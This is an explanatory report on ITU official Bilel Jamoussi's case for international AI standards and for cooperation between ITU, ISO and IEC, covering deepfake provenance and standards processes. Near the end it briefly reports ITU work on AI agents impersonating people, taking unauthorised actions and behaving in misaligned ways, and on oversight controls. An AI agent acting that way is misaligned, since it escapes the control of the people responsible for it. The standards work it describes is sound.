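# Bilel Jamoussi on international AI standards and cooperation between standards bodies

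## Who is Bilel Jamoussi, and which organisations does he speak for?

Bilel Jamoussi is a Tunisian engineer and senior official at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. He argues that international technical standards turn broad principles for AI into engineering practice and so give people reason to trust AI. He also argues that ITU should develop those standards with other bodies, above all the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

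Jamoussi is deputy to the director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, the secretariat for ITU's standards work. His official ITU biography, *Bilel JAMOUSSI*, also lists him as chief of the Study Groups and Policy Department, which serves the study groups, the committees in which ITU's members draft standards. He co-founded and manages the summit of AI for Good, ITU's programme on AI uses, standards and skills. The summit meets in Geneva every year, and he makes many of his public remarks there.

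Before joining ITU in 2010, Jamoussi worked for a company that sold equipment and in standards bodies outside the UN system. His CV, which Zhao (2022) sent to member governments as ITU's secretary-general in *Candidacy for the post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)*, lists five years as an engineer at the Canadian equipment maker Nortel and its research arm, from 1994, and then ten as Nortel's director of standardization, until 2009. He holds 23 US patents and is a senior member of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards. He also edited RFC 3212, an internet specification for signalling between routers.

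In 2022 he ran for the director's job and lost. Member states gave 93 votes to Seizo Onoe of Japan, 65 to Jamoussi and 21 to Thomas Zielke of Germany, according to ITU's *الانتخابات* (Arabic for "elections"). He said in Telecom Review Africa's *Dr. Bilel Jamoussi* that Arab ministers and the African Union's Executive Council had backed him. He was already campaigning on cooperation, saying in an interview, ITU News Magazine's *Bilel Jamoussi* (2022), that members needed a neutral platform that could collaborate with other standards bodies and decide by consensus. AI comes up only twice in that interview, as a help towards the UN's development goals and as an office tool for the bureau.

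Onoe and Jamoussi both kept their posts after ITU's elections in Doha in November 2026. Member states re-elected Onoe on 13 November. He was the only candidate, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026). His second term runs from January 2027 to December 2030, and ITU's rules do not allow a third. The American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, also stays on, as Alexander (2026) reported in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*. Members elect the secretary-general, the deputy secretary-general and the three bureau directors, but not the directors' deputies, such as Jamoussi, as ITU explains in its guide to the process. Jamoussi's slides for a talk in Montreal on 29 June, *ITU & the AI for Good Summit journey* (2026), give his title as "Deputy to the Director", and his speaker profile, AI for Good's *Bilel Jamoussi*, still listed him as deputy director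 after the vote.

### What a standard is, and how it comes to bind anyone

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out terms, requirements, methods or guidance for a product or process. Philippe Metzger, the chief executive of IEC, used a supermarket's automatic door as an example on a panel that Jamoussi moderated in May 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024). The door has to stay open when somebody is standing in it. A standard for such doors can specify how the electronics must react to a danger and how a laboratory can check that they do.

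The work usually starts with a member who wants a standard, not with the secretariat. Experts from companies, public authorities, universities and other groups draft a text, the members comment, and the draft goes round again until no important party still objects on a point of substance. This is called consensus, and it doesn't require unanimity. Sergio Mujica, then ISO's chief executive, told the same panel that he could hire two or three experts and have a new standard in two weeks. It would lack the open process that he thought made a standard worth having, in which everybody can take part, including people who disagree with the proposal. At ITU, a world assembly meets every four years to set the topics, and the study groups then write the standards, which ITU calls Recommendations.

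The finished document is voluntary. A door maker may ignore it, and nobody from Geneva will come to inspect the doors. It gains force when someone with power over the maker refers to it:

- A legislature can require doors in public buildings to meet the standard. It can also take a softer line and presume that a door which meets the standard is safe, leaving the maker free to prove safety some other way.
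- A hospital that is buying doors can write the standard into the contract. The maker then owes compliance to that customer, whatever the law says.
- Under the World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates doors should generally start from the relevant international standard, if there is a suitable one, so that national peculiarities do not shut out foreign goods.

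In each case, somebody may want proof that a product meets a standard. Conformity assessment checks whether it does through testing, inspection or certification.

Metzger offered Europe as evidence of how far this can go. By his count, 80 percent or more of the European standards in IEC's field are IEC standards or build on them. Metzger heads IEC, and the figure reflects well on it. The figure also concerns electrical technology, where regulators have had more than a century to get used to IEC's documents, so it doesn't show that AI standards will be adopted as widely.

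### ITU, ISO and IEC

The three organisations all have their headquarters in Geneva, and outsiders easily confuse them.

| | Founded | Members | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 1865 | 194 states; also over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations | Telecommunications and digital networks, radio spectrum, satellite orbits |
| IEC | 1906 | National committees | Electrical and electronic technology; also runs conformity assessment systems |
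| ISO | 1947 | National standards bodies, in about 170 countries | Most other fields, including management methods |

The difference between ITU, ISO and IEC that matters most for Jamoussi's argument is their membership. ITU is an organisation of governments, which elect its leaders and set its mandate, though companies can also join and contribute directly to the technical work. In ISO and IEC, each country has one member, which may be a public agency, a private association or a mixture, and a company normally takes part through its country's member. A joint standard therefore has to satisfy two rather different groups of members.

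The three organisations have a standing partnership, the World Standards Cooperation, which Mujica described as a way to coordinate their technical work and promote standardization in public. The boards that manage technical work in each organisation compare their programmes to share information, avoid writing the same standard twice or sometimes write one together. The drafting is still done by the members' committees.

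The main committee for general AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint technical committee for information technology that ISO and IEC run without ITU. Metzger and Mujica's 2024 list of its subjects includes terminology, the explainability of machine-learning models, unwanted bias, human oversight, data quality and the use of AI in safety systems. At the end of 2023, ISO and IEC published a management standard from SC 42 that sets out how an organisation of any size should assign responsibility for its AI and deal with the risks.

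ITU's own AI standards are mostly about using AI in ITU's fields, such as running networks, compressing video or saving energy in data centres. Onoe told the May 2024 panel that ITU had published over 100 and had around 120 in preparation. That October, ITU (2024) put the number in preparation at over 150. A year later, ITU (2025) gave a total of over 470, published or in development. Jamoussi's slides of June 2026 repeat the 470 but apply it to "AI standards & publications", so part of the growth may come from a wider definition. The documents an AI regulator would probably turn to first, on bias or risk management, are largely the work of a subcommittee of ITU's partners, ISO and IEC. Jamoussi therefore has a practical reason to talk about cooperation, because without them ITU could speak for only part of the field.

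### The two mandates of 2024

Two texts from the autumn of 2024 give ITU officials something to point to when they call for joint work on AI.

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN in September. Of its paragraphs 58 to 60, which often appear together, only paragraph 58 concerns standards bodies. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces that paragraph, in which governments call on standards organisations to collaborate in promoting "interoperable artificial intelligence standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". In paragraph 59, the governments themselves promise to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI that preserves linguistic and cultural diversity. In paragraph 60, they encourage international partnerships for training and education, for access to open models, data and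 computing power, and for the participation of small firms.

Paragraph 58 is a single sentence that names no organisation, sets no deadline and doesn't specify what collaboration should consist of. In paragraph 69, the governments name ITU as one of several UN bodies whose contribution to digital cooperation they recognise. The UN has asked standards bodies to work together on AI, but it would be a stretch to say that it has put ITU in charge of this collaboration.

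The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which meets every four years to govern ITU's standards work, adopted ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) in New Delhi that October. The assembly instructs the study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies, and to keep the existing AI standards up to date. It tells the director of the standards bureau to share information about this work among members, with developing countries particularly in mind. The director and ITU's other leaders are also to support AI for Good, give developing countries technical guidance and look for opportunities "as appropriate" for cooperation on international standards. The assembly invites members to promote the resulting standards and share their experience.

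Most of these clauses include the limit "in relation to telecommunications/ICTs", or similar wording, and the assembly noted that many other bodies were developing AI standards within their own mandates. ITU later interpreted the resolution more broadly. In its 2025 contribution to a UN commission, it wrote that the resolution emphasised its "recognized role in establishing trusted AI standards", and did not mention the limit. Jamoussi organised the New Delhi assembly and was secretary of its plenary, so he knows the limit well.

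The mandate may have changed slightly since. Governments at the Doha conference made AI standards for security and interoperability one of ITU's priorities for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Before the conference, the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, had opposed proposals to extend ITU's remit into internet architecture, which other bodies handle. ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how governments settled those proposals, and it restricts the provisional Final Acts to authorised users. An ITU official who calls for cooperation on digital standards therefore does so amid a long-running dispute over ITU's remit.

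### What he has said, and where

Jamoussi has made his case mostly in speech, and some occasions reveal more of his own views than others. The 2022 campaign produced a written interview and a vision statement. He moderated the panel with Metzger, Mujica and Onoe at the AI for Good summit in May 2024, and another panel there in July 2025. In Zurich in 2024 he gave a keynote and sat on a panel, so the arguments from that occasion are his own. He has also given interviews, including the Digitel Talk podcast *Dr Bilel Jamoussi, ITU*, in which he and two hosts from the telecoms industry discussed faster standards development, inclusion and the environmental cost of AI. The most recent item, the Montreal slides of June 2026, is useful for figures and for how ITU organises its AI work, but contains hardly any argument.

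The fullest transcripts are from the two panels he moderated, but a moderator mainly asks questions. In the half-hour panel of May 2024, his most substantial remark of his own was that AI is "just another topic, another technology, another frontier", one that the three organisations are well equipped to handle. As time ran out, he asked the panellists a leading question, whether they could reassure those who govern AI that the World Standards Cooperation was coordinating the field, and told them it was a yes-or-no question. The recorded answer is "Of course, of course." The summary above the transcript describes this as a collective reassurance by the panellists and "a clear indication of their dedication".

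Software produced both that summary and the transcript, and Digital Watch warns that it cannot guarantee their accuracy. Some mistakes are harmless, such as "Mojica" for Mujica and "Sezio" for Seizo Onoe. Others affect the meaning. Onoe appears to warn that AI-generated content may cause "defects and misinformation", where he almost certainly said "deepfakes", and a question from Jamoussi to Mujica has its words in the wrong order. Such a transcript is usable for the gist of what was said, but not reliable for fine points that depend on a single word.

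His position also limits what he can say publicly. As a UN official, he speaks within the policy that member states have set and under a director they elected. He could hardly tell an audience that ITU should leave AI to ISO and IEC, or that a particular government was holding up a standard, even if he believed it. His silence on ITU's weaknesses is therefore little evidence of what he thinks of them. The 2022 campaign papers are the only place where he spoke as a candidate rather than for the bureau, and in them he was asking governments for their votes.

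## Why does he say standards help to govern AI and build trust?

Jamoussi has made his case a sentence or two at a time, on panels, in interviews and in press releases. Together these remarks form a four-step argument.

He starts from the premise that governments have principles for AI and, increasingly, laws, but lack the technical means to carry them out. When he opened the May 2024 panel, he recalled a morning of talks about "having standards to base that governance on", according to Digital Watch's transcript. For example, a law can require AI-generated pictures to be recognisable as such, but somebody still has to decide what mark a picture should carry, where in the file it goes and how a phone can find it.

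In World Standards Cooperation's press release *AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration launches two papers* (2025), Jamoussi said that standards for verifying authenticity and origin would give governments "the technical tools essential to cohesive action internationally". ITU went further in a speech from its secretary-general's office, arguing that with a standard you "take a value and build it into the way AI actually operates".

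The next step in the argument is that countries will accept such tools if they have helped to make them. Zheng's *Navigating AI Standards* quotes him as saying in Zurich in 2024 that "we must continue coming together" to develop standards for each new frontier. On the panel he moderated in July 2025, he said that standards bodies provide a platform and that experts do the hard work (Digital Watch, *High-level AI Standards panel*, 2025). He says less about consensus than his colleagues do. On his 2024 panel, Mujica of ISO defended it most fully.

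Jamoussi's last reason is experience. He said in Zurich that standards have helped people through "revolution after revolution", so nobody needs to build a new institution for AI. In May 2024 he called AI "just another topic" for ITU, ISO and IEC, and said that their process "is ready".

The first two steps are sound, within limits. A phone call can cross a border because the networks on both sides follow the same specifications, and no treaty on the freedom to communicate could have achieved that by itself. But the method works best when engineers can turn a value into something they can test. They can test where a picture came from, but fairness in lending is harder because people disagree about what a fair decision is, and a technical committee has no special authority to settle it. Sung Hwan Cho, ISO's president, told the July 2025 panel that AI developers often overlook ethical and social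 effects, and that standards should cover those too. Standards bodies' past successes with plugs and video formats offer little guidance on such questions.

### From a glossary to a specification

Jamoussi's answer to the difficulty is that standards come at different levels, as he explained on the Zurich panel in remarks that Zheng paraphrased for AI for Good. Products from different manufacturers need detailed specifications if they have to work together. In a new field such as AI, the first step is often a glossary. Once people share a vocabulary, they can write guidelines and then more detailed technical frameworks.

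Starting with words may look timid, but it has practical consequences. Buttle and Parokkil (2025), in *Building trust in multimedia authenticity through international standards*, a policy paper that the three organisations' secretariats helped to prepare, separate three terms that people often mix up:

- Misinformation is false, but the person who shares it means no harm.
- Disinformation is false, and somebody made or spread it in order to mislead, harm or manipulate.
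- Malinformation is true, and somebody uses it out of context to do harm, for instance by publishing a private photograph in revenge.

A ban on harmful "false content" would not cover the photograph, because it is genuine. Two countries that define "disinformation" differently will also find it hard to write a joint rule on it.

A glossary or a guideline, however, leaves companies a lot of freedom. An audience member in Zurich asked whether ISO standards offered too much leeway, given that some specifications do not necessarily comply with regulation. Cindy Parokkil, who leads ISO's work on standards and public policy, replied that if a regulator refers to a standard, a company that demonstrates it meets the standard is complying with the regulation. She agreed that the standard was a set of guidelines, and called this "the beauty of it", because each organisation can apply the standard to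 its own circumstances.

Her two points are in tension. If meeting the standard counts as obeying the law, a looser standard makes the law easier to satisfy. Two banks could follow the same guideline on bias, choose different measures of bias and both pass. The first point also holds only where a regulator has referred to the standard, and the questioner was worried about cases where standards and regulation don't match. Another panellist, Ladina Caduff of Microsoft Switzerland, said that her company had used its own responsible AI standard since 2019 and was now checking how its approach compared with the new ISO one. A flexible standard is easier for a company in that position to adopt, but it may also let the company change little about what it already does.

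Jamoussi's answer, based on levels, is better than Parokkil's. On his account, early standards leave leeway and later ones are more precise. Whether that satisfies a regulator depends on how long the detailed standards take to arrive.

### Deepfakes, and how to prove where a picture came from

The risk he raises most often is the deepfake, an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. He told Le Poidevin (2025), in *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes*, that trust in social media has dropped significantly because "people don't know what's true and ...".

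Surveys show that trust is low, but they show less clearly that deepfakes are the reason. Fewer than four in ten people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted the news they saw, according to GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’*, but that figure covers news in general. The same survey found that people were turning more to social media and chatbots for news, which would be odd if fakes were driving them away. Deepfakes may well be one cause of the low trust, alongside politics and older disputes with the press.

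ITU held a workshop on deepfakes on 31 May 2024. Jamoussi opened it by saying that governments were giving deepfakes high priority, and he spoke again in the closing session. ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024) explains why the speakers did not want to rely on detection. A typical detector is a program trained on a large collection of real and fake images to tell them apart. It looks for blurred edges, strange reflections in the eyes or a face without the faint changes of colour that a pulse produces. It may miss fakes made by a new method because its training images included nothing like them.

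The alternative is to attach evidence of origin to the content. Suppose that a photographer takes a picture of a flood:

1. The camera computes a short code from the image data. It puts the code in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret digital key.
2. A newspaper's editing program crops the picture, adds the crop to the record and signs the new version.
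3. A reader's phone recomputes the code and checks the signatures. If someone has altered the picture since the last signature, the codes no longer match.

An image generator can sign its output in the same way, with a statement that AI made the picture. The best-known format for such records is Content Credentials, based on a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose chair in 2024 came from Microsoft. The signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine. Someone can use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen, and the private photograph published in revenge would pass every check.

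The record is also easy to remove, because a screenshot copies the picture without its attached data. Engineers therefore add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can read. A good watermark can survive cropping, added noise and a photograph of the screen. A third technique, fingerprinting, computes a code from the content and looks for a match in a database of known originals, without adding anything to the file. The phone can then use the watermark or fingerprint to find the lost record. ITU considers none of the three techniques durable enough alone and recommends using them together.

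A determined forger can still defeat the combination. Redrawing a marked image with another generator can destroy many invisible watermarks. A forger can also use a tool that never adds a mark, such as an openly available model running on a private computer. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of a fake, because photos from old cameras and genuine pictures forwarded as screenshots may also lack one. If most fakes made with responsible companies' tools carry a label, viewers may even trust unlabelled fakes more.

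The method can help honest people prove that a recording is genuine, because they can produce a signed original. Sam Gregory, director of the human rights group WITNESS, pointed out at the workshop that people also dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. He added that how content was made, its context and how it spreads may matter more than who made it, and that identifying the maker raises privacy questions. A year later, Le Poidevin reported, ITU was developing standards for video watermarks that would contain the creator's identity and the time. That is useful for a news agency, but somebody filming soldiers at a checkpoint might reasonably want the watermark to include the time and not their name.

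### What a regulator could do with this

The workshop ended with an agreement to set up a standing group, which ITU convenes under the World Standards Cooperation. The group maps existing standards, looks for gaps, spreads information and talks to governments about policy, according to AI for Good's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*. Alessandra Sala of the picture agency Shutterstock chairs it. *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity* (Sala, 2025) lists members including Adobe, Microsoft, C2PA, WITNESS and a Chinese research academy. Sala names no social media company, although several belong to C2PA.

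The multimedia authenticity collaboration published two papers on 11 July 2025. The technical paper maps more than 35 existing standards, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, and sorts them into five clusters: provenance, trust and authenticity, identifiers for digital files, declarations of rights, and watermarking. The policy paper, by Buttle and Parokkil, contains checklists and a matrix that regulators can use to decide what to regulate, whether to make it compulsory and how much effort to demand.

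In the case of the flood picture, a regulator could leave camera makers free to decide, require companies that offer image generators to sign and watermark what the generators produce, and require platforms to preserve and display the record. A standard makes the last duty easy to check, because an inspector can upload a signed test picture and see whether the record is still there when the picture appears in a feed. Helena Leurent of Consumers International argued at the workshop that the burden of proof should not lie with consumers, which is a reason to put the duty on companies rather than on readers with a checking app.

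Jamoussi's phrase about technical tools therefore has some merit. But much depends on adoption, and the evidence on adoption is less encouraging. In 2024 ITU wrote that Content Credentials would have to be everywhere, on all devices and platforms, to work. In July 2025 Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who helps lead the collaboration's technical work, told Le Poidevin that more of the places where people look at content needed to display the information. By then Adobe had been working on deepfakes for six years. In 2026 the collaboration published a revised technical paper and a new policy paper on how the law is developing in different regions. Sala presented both in *Building trust in AI-generated media*, but she still listed how platforms will communicate authenticity and how users will make decisions among the questions for research. She also wanted governments to write media literacy into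 their deepfake laws, since technology alone would not be enough.

The papers are also not standards. Buttle and Parokkil's paper carries a disclaimer that it has not been formally approved and does not necessarily represent the views of the organisations' members. Jamoussi's argument depends on open consensus to make a document acceptable across borders, but the collaboration's best-known products did not go through that process. The field's central specification came from an industry coalition. The Geneva organisations have so far contributed mostly a map, advice for governments and a place to meet.

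### Is the process ready?

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, made the bluntest challenge as a guest on Jamoussi's own panel in July 2025. He said the way standards bodies usually develop standards was "not fit for purpose" for AI, and he wanted them to become quicker by working more closely together. Jamoussi thanked him and called on the next speaker. The example of speed Jamoussi gave that morning was the shared database, a "fast-track operation" that had taken less than a year. But the database is a catalogue, which doesn't require consensus on technical content.

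ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, while AI developers now release new models several times a year. *AI for Good 2026*, ITU's own account of that summer's summit, reports that automated traffic had passed half of all internet traffic, much sooner than anyone expected. The figure is rough, since it includes simple bots as well as AI, but ITU used it to make the same point as Gill, that standards "need to keep pace".

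A second reason to doubt that the process was ready in 2024 is that an organisation can have an excellent procedure for agreeing on a text and still not know what test to put in it. Later in the panel on which Jamoussi used the word "ready", Metzger of IEC said that nobody had yet worked out how to assess whether products that use AI conform to a standard. His experts were working on it, and he had no services to offer. A laboratory can test an automatic door against a list of known dangers, but an AI system is harder to certify because its behaviour depends on training and its maker may update it next month.

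On 9 July 2026, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It named the risks of agents impersonating people or organisations and taking unauthorised actions across connected systems. The group was to meet first in Paris on 30 November and 1 December (Secure Identity Alliance, *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026*), nearly five months after the announcement, and again in January 2027.

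Even then, the group will do only what its published terms of reference call "pre-standardization", which covers common terms, use cases, possible architectures, criteria for assessing security and a list of gaps. In Jamoussi's scheme, this work is the glossary stage, with some guidelines. Other committees, in ITU or elsewhere, would turn the results into standards. AI governance and the protocols that agents use are out of scope. Meanwhile, companies are already using agents, and many cannot say how many they are running or what each one may do, as Constantin (2026) noted in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*.

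ITU had begun work on AI agents before that July. Its security committee, ITU-T Study Group 17, already had eight items on agents in development and added 17 more at a meeting in June, according to *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), which it sent to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The committee approved none of the 25 at that meeting, but it moved one, on security requirements for AI systems in general, to the stage at which member states are consulted before approval. One of the new items is a technical report on weaknesses in OpenClaw, an agent framework. The software may change considerably before the committee agrees on the report.

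The best reply to all this is that a fast standard is worth little if nobody adopts it. The signed flood picture's record, for example, is useful only if the camera, the editing program, the platform and the phone can all read it, so agreement among the companies that make them is a large part of the standard. Farzaneh Badiei, who founded the research firm Digital Medusa, told Le Poidevin that harmful deepfakes can be more effective when there are "patchworks of standards and solutions". Kathleen Kramer, then president of the IEEE, told the July panel that about 300 people worked on the first draft of one IEEE standard and some 2,000 eventually took part. She argued that this kind of work lets a text from 2017 still apply today. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs ITU's security committee, said the new focus group was moving swiftly but "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right".

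This is a strong argument for standards that connect many companies' products. It is weaker for safety requirements for a handful of AI developers, where a regulator needs a sound test quickly and doesn't need 194 states to agree on it. Consensus can also be reached outside the Geneva organisations. A group of interested companies wrote the C2PA specification, and standards bodies from Europe, South Korea and Japan are exploring an industry-led alliance for AI modelled on the partnership behind mobile phone networks, as Telecompaper reported in *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. "Ready" seems a fair word for the Geneva organisations' ability to spread and maintain a specification once the technology has settled, but too strong a word for AI agents in 2026.

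### Which risks he talks about

Jamoussi's public remarks on AI are mostly about its benefits, such as diagnosis where doctors are scarce, earlier detection of crop disease and better warnings of natural disasters. In a podcast that Mukherjee summarised, he named risks that come from people misusing AI or from its unequal spread. These were deepfakes in election years, the lack of data centres in poor countries, and unequal access to technology, including the gap between men and women in Africa. In the Digitel Talk interview, he also mentioned AI's harm to the environment.

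He does not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it, or misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The closest he comes in the podcast is a general remark that humanity's values must guide AI. His position may partly explain this, since ITU's member states have given it a mandate for telecommunications, not for the behaviour of advanced models. Others in the same settings have gone further. On the Zurich panel, Elham Tabassi of the US standards institute NIST presented a list of 12 risks of generative AI that included the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear information.

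ITU's committees have also gone further than he has. The focus group's terms of reference cover human oversight, including when a person should step in, and ways to withdraw trust from an agent that starts to behave abnormally. One of the security committee's new items explicitly covers "misaligned" behaviour in advanced AI systems and draws on developers' published test results. ITU-T Study Group 17 describes its purpose as proposing controls to manage the behaviour of one or more agents. Such controls address the problem much more directly than a digital identity does, because an agent with a valid certificate can still do something its owner never wanted.

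## How does he think standards bodies should work together?

Jamoussi gave his views on cooperation in short remarks between other people's speeches, mostly on the July 2025 panel that Digital Watch transcribed. Britain's AI Standards Hub already had a database of standards, and he said ITU had been talking to the hub "to ensure we don't duplicate" and to use what already existed. After Onoe mentioned recent joint papers, Jamoussi added that "we collaborate and we publish together". He closed by inviting other organisations to join. He also thanked the IEEE. Its standards association belongs to all three of ITU's sectors (radio, standardization and development), and he said this membership links the two organisations' work.

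He called this "collaboration with teeth", which usually implies a power to enforce, but nobody has that power here. Neither ITU nor ISO can order the other to drop a project. His examples, joint publications and a shared catalogue, are real products, but each body can produce them without changing its own plans.

In a 2024 interview with Telecom Review Asia, he extended the idea to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. His example was the OpenWallet Forum, which ITU and the Linux Foundation set up to work on digital identity documents and payments. Combining standards work with open-source development makes sense because programmers who try to build a wallet from a draft standard will soon find the clauses that don't work.

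### From exchanging information to sharing a standard

Mujica gave the fullest account of methods, on the May 2024 panel. He said that users don't much care whether a standard comes from ITU, IEC or ISO, and that many are confused about which one they need. How closely the three should cooperate depends on the topic. Suppose that ITU wants a standard for AI that reroutes calls when a mobile mast fails, while SC 42 is working on the quality of training data:

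- **Exchange of information.** The committees tell each other what they are writing, and each publishes its own document.
- **Interoperability or mutual recognition.** ITU accepts SC 42's checks on data quality instead of inventing its own, so a phone company has to do them only once.
- **Co-creation.** Experts from all three organisations write one text, which carries three logos. Mujica called this the ultimate goal, "when appropriate".

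His example of co-creation was High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC), a standard for compressing video. Uncompressed ultra-high-definition video at 60 frames per second and 24 bits per pixel takes about 12 gigabits per second, far more than most home connections can carry. An encoder therefore splits each frame into blocks and predicts each block from its neighbours or from another frame. It sends only the instructions for the prediction and the remaining error. The television makes the same prediction and adds the error back. Both ends must predict in exactly the same way, so the standard fixes what the television must do and leaves companies free to compete on better encoders.

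ITU's group of video experts and MPEG, its counterpart at ISO and IEC, formed a joint team in 2010. In 2013 the organisations published the same technical text under two numbers, H.265 at ITU and 23008-2 at ISO and IEC, so a television maker could build one decoder instead of two. The format needed roughly half as much data as its predecessor for the same picture quality.

The joint standard, HEVC, prevented duplication between the Geneva organisations, but it didn't prevent a competing standard from outside them. Many companies held patents on techniques in HEVC and licensed them through several competing pools, so a manufacturer could not easily work out what it would owe. Google, Amazon, Netflix and others later backed a rival format, AV1, intended to be royalty-free.

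Video was also unusually well suited to a joint standard, because both groups wanted smaller files and could measure whether a proposal produced them. Experts writing a standard on human oversight of AI have no comparable measure to settle their arguments, and they may not agree on its purpose.

Mujica thought cooperation was just as valuable when it resulted in nobody writing a second standard. He may well be right, but this benefit is hard to check because no organisation publishes a list of the standards it decided not to write.

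### How the three organisations compare their plans

The technical boards of ITU, ISO and IEC set up the Standardization Programme Coordination Group in 2018. Under its terms of reference, staff must tell the group when someone proposes a new field of work that might interest more than one organisation. Its members then say whether they see a common interest. If they broadly agree that there is one, they have two weeks to recommend what to do, and the boards make the decision. The group might recommend a joint working group, a joint committee or a looser arrangement between committee leaders.

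The group's annual report, circulated by ITU (2025), gives some of the few published figures on how this works. By January 2025 the group had reviewed 79 proposals, and 53 of them interested more than one organisation. It made 39 recommendations, of which the boards took up 22. The report calls that number low and explains that some proposals went on hold or into existing committees, so the boards did not ignore all of the other 17.

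Two-thirds of the proposals touched on another organisation's interests, which is a good reason to have such a group. But the group saw only 79 proposals in about six years, while ISO alone starts about 1,500 projects a year, according to its head of standards development, José-Ignacio Alcorta, who spoke at a session recorded in ITU's *Setting Standards for Sustainable Development* (2023). The group mostly sees proposals for whole new fields. The 11 in its latest report included yoga, cannabis facilities and second-hand goods as well as AI. The group may never see a new AI standard that a committee starts within its existing field.

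For existing work, the group keeps a map of AI standards down to individual documents, which it was turning into an interactive tool in 2025. It can also encourage the leaders of overlapping committees to talk to each other. ITU's five representatives in the group work for Apple, NEC, Ericsson, Orange and ZTE, so companies that write the standards also help coordinate them.

### Do ITU and SC 42 do the same work?

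On paper, the boundary between ITU and SC 42 is unclear. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) defines the subcommittee's scope as "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", without limiting it to any industry. The plan also gives SC 42 the role of guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, but no such role towards ITU. In a 2022 roadmap, ITU listed nine of its own standardization study groups as developing AI standards, alongside SC 42, the IEEE and others. A separate ITU coordination activity follows what those bodies publish and looks for gaps, according to its terms of reference.

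When ITU proposed work on telecommunication networks designed around AI, the coordination group identified related work in SC 42 and another ISO and IEC subcommittee, and listed both as possible partners. Work on AI security may also overlap. A draft from ITU's security committee on security requirements for AI systems in general does not sound confined to networks, and ISO and IEC's information-security subcommittee has had a project on threats to AI systems.

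This is evidence that the standards cover overlapping subjects, which isn't necessarily wasteful. A general standard on data quality and a specialized one for phone networks can fit together well if the second builds on the first. Overlap is harmful when two standards define the same term differently or require incompatible tests. These documents contain no example of such a pair, but they don't rule one out. In July 2025, Gill said that governments and companies were often confused by the number of standards and that some "may be overlapping", but added that he wasn't saying they were.

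In May 2024, Jamoussi's closing question to a panel was whether the three organisations were coordinating AI standards. The answer was yes, but Digital Watch's transcript includes it in his own turn, so it is unclear who gave it. He then apologised for putting the panellists on the spot and said he had thought the answer would be yes. *AI Governance Day*, ITU's own report on the event, calls the response "unanimously positive".

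The panellists ran the organisations they were discussing, and the recorded reply contains no figures. A government can take the reply as a sincere assurance that the three leaders wanted to cooperate and had a channel for it. To find out whether the coordination worked, somebody would have to count conflicting standards, ask users about them, and check how often a committee changed its plans after a warning. The 22 recommendations that the boards took up come closest to such a measure, and they cover subjects from labelling to ports.

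### Health, and the rest of the UN

ITU cooperates with UN agencies that have expertise in fields where people want to use AI. This cooperation is most developed in health, where ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran a focus group on AI for health from 2018 to 2023. According to Jamoussi's slides of June 2026, the group produced 36 documents on ethics, regulation, technology, and clinical evaluation and uses.

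The group also worked on a framework for benchmarking. Suppose a company sells a program that finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The company's own tests may overstate the program's accuracy, because the company may have trained it on very similar X-rays. An independent tester can run the program on X-rays the company has never seen and compare its answers with those of doctors. ITU knows how to specify such a test, but WHO, not ITU, has authority on what counts as a correct diagnosis.

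A focus group's documents are not standards, but some of them reached people who could use them when WHO published the work on regulation as its own guidance in 2023. ITU and WHO then continued with a broader initiative on AI for health, which the World Intellectual Property Organization joined. ITU has similar arrangements for farming and natural disasters.

The UN inter-agency working group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead, brings UN agencies together on AI policy, ethics and training. It helped prepare principles for the agencies' own use of AI, and a 2024 white paper on which existing UN institutions and rules could serve AI governance. It doesn't write technical standards or settle disputes between ITU and SC 42.

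Cooperation between standards bodies can also start outside Geneva, with a national government. The French environment ministry led an effort that brought together experts from ISO, ITU and the IEEE to coordinate standards for AI's environmental impact. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) dates the effort's launch to October 2024 and lists better use of the resources the bodies spend on the subject as one of its aims. A government with a particular problem may be better placed to bring the bodies together than any of them is.

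### Would one centre be a mistake?

Jamoussi asked his July 2025 panel whether a shared database would help coordination. Gill said he might not answer directly, then warned that "centralization will not help because it's an emerging field". He argued that nobody yet knows all the directions AI will take, so standards bodies should widen their contacts, including with the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

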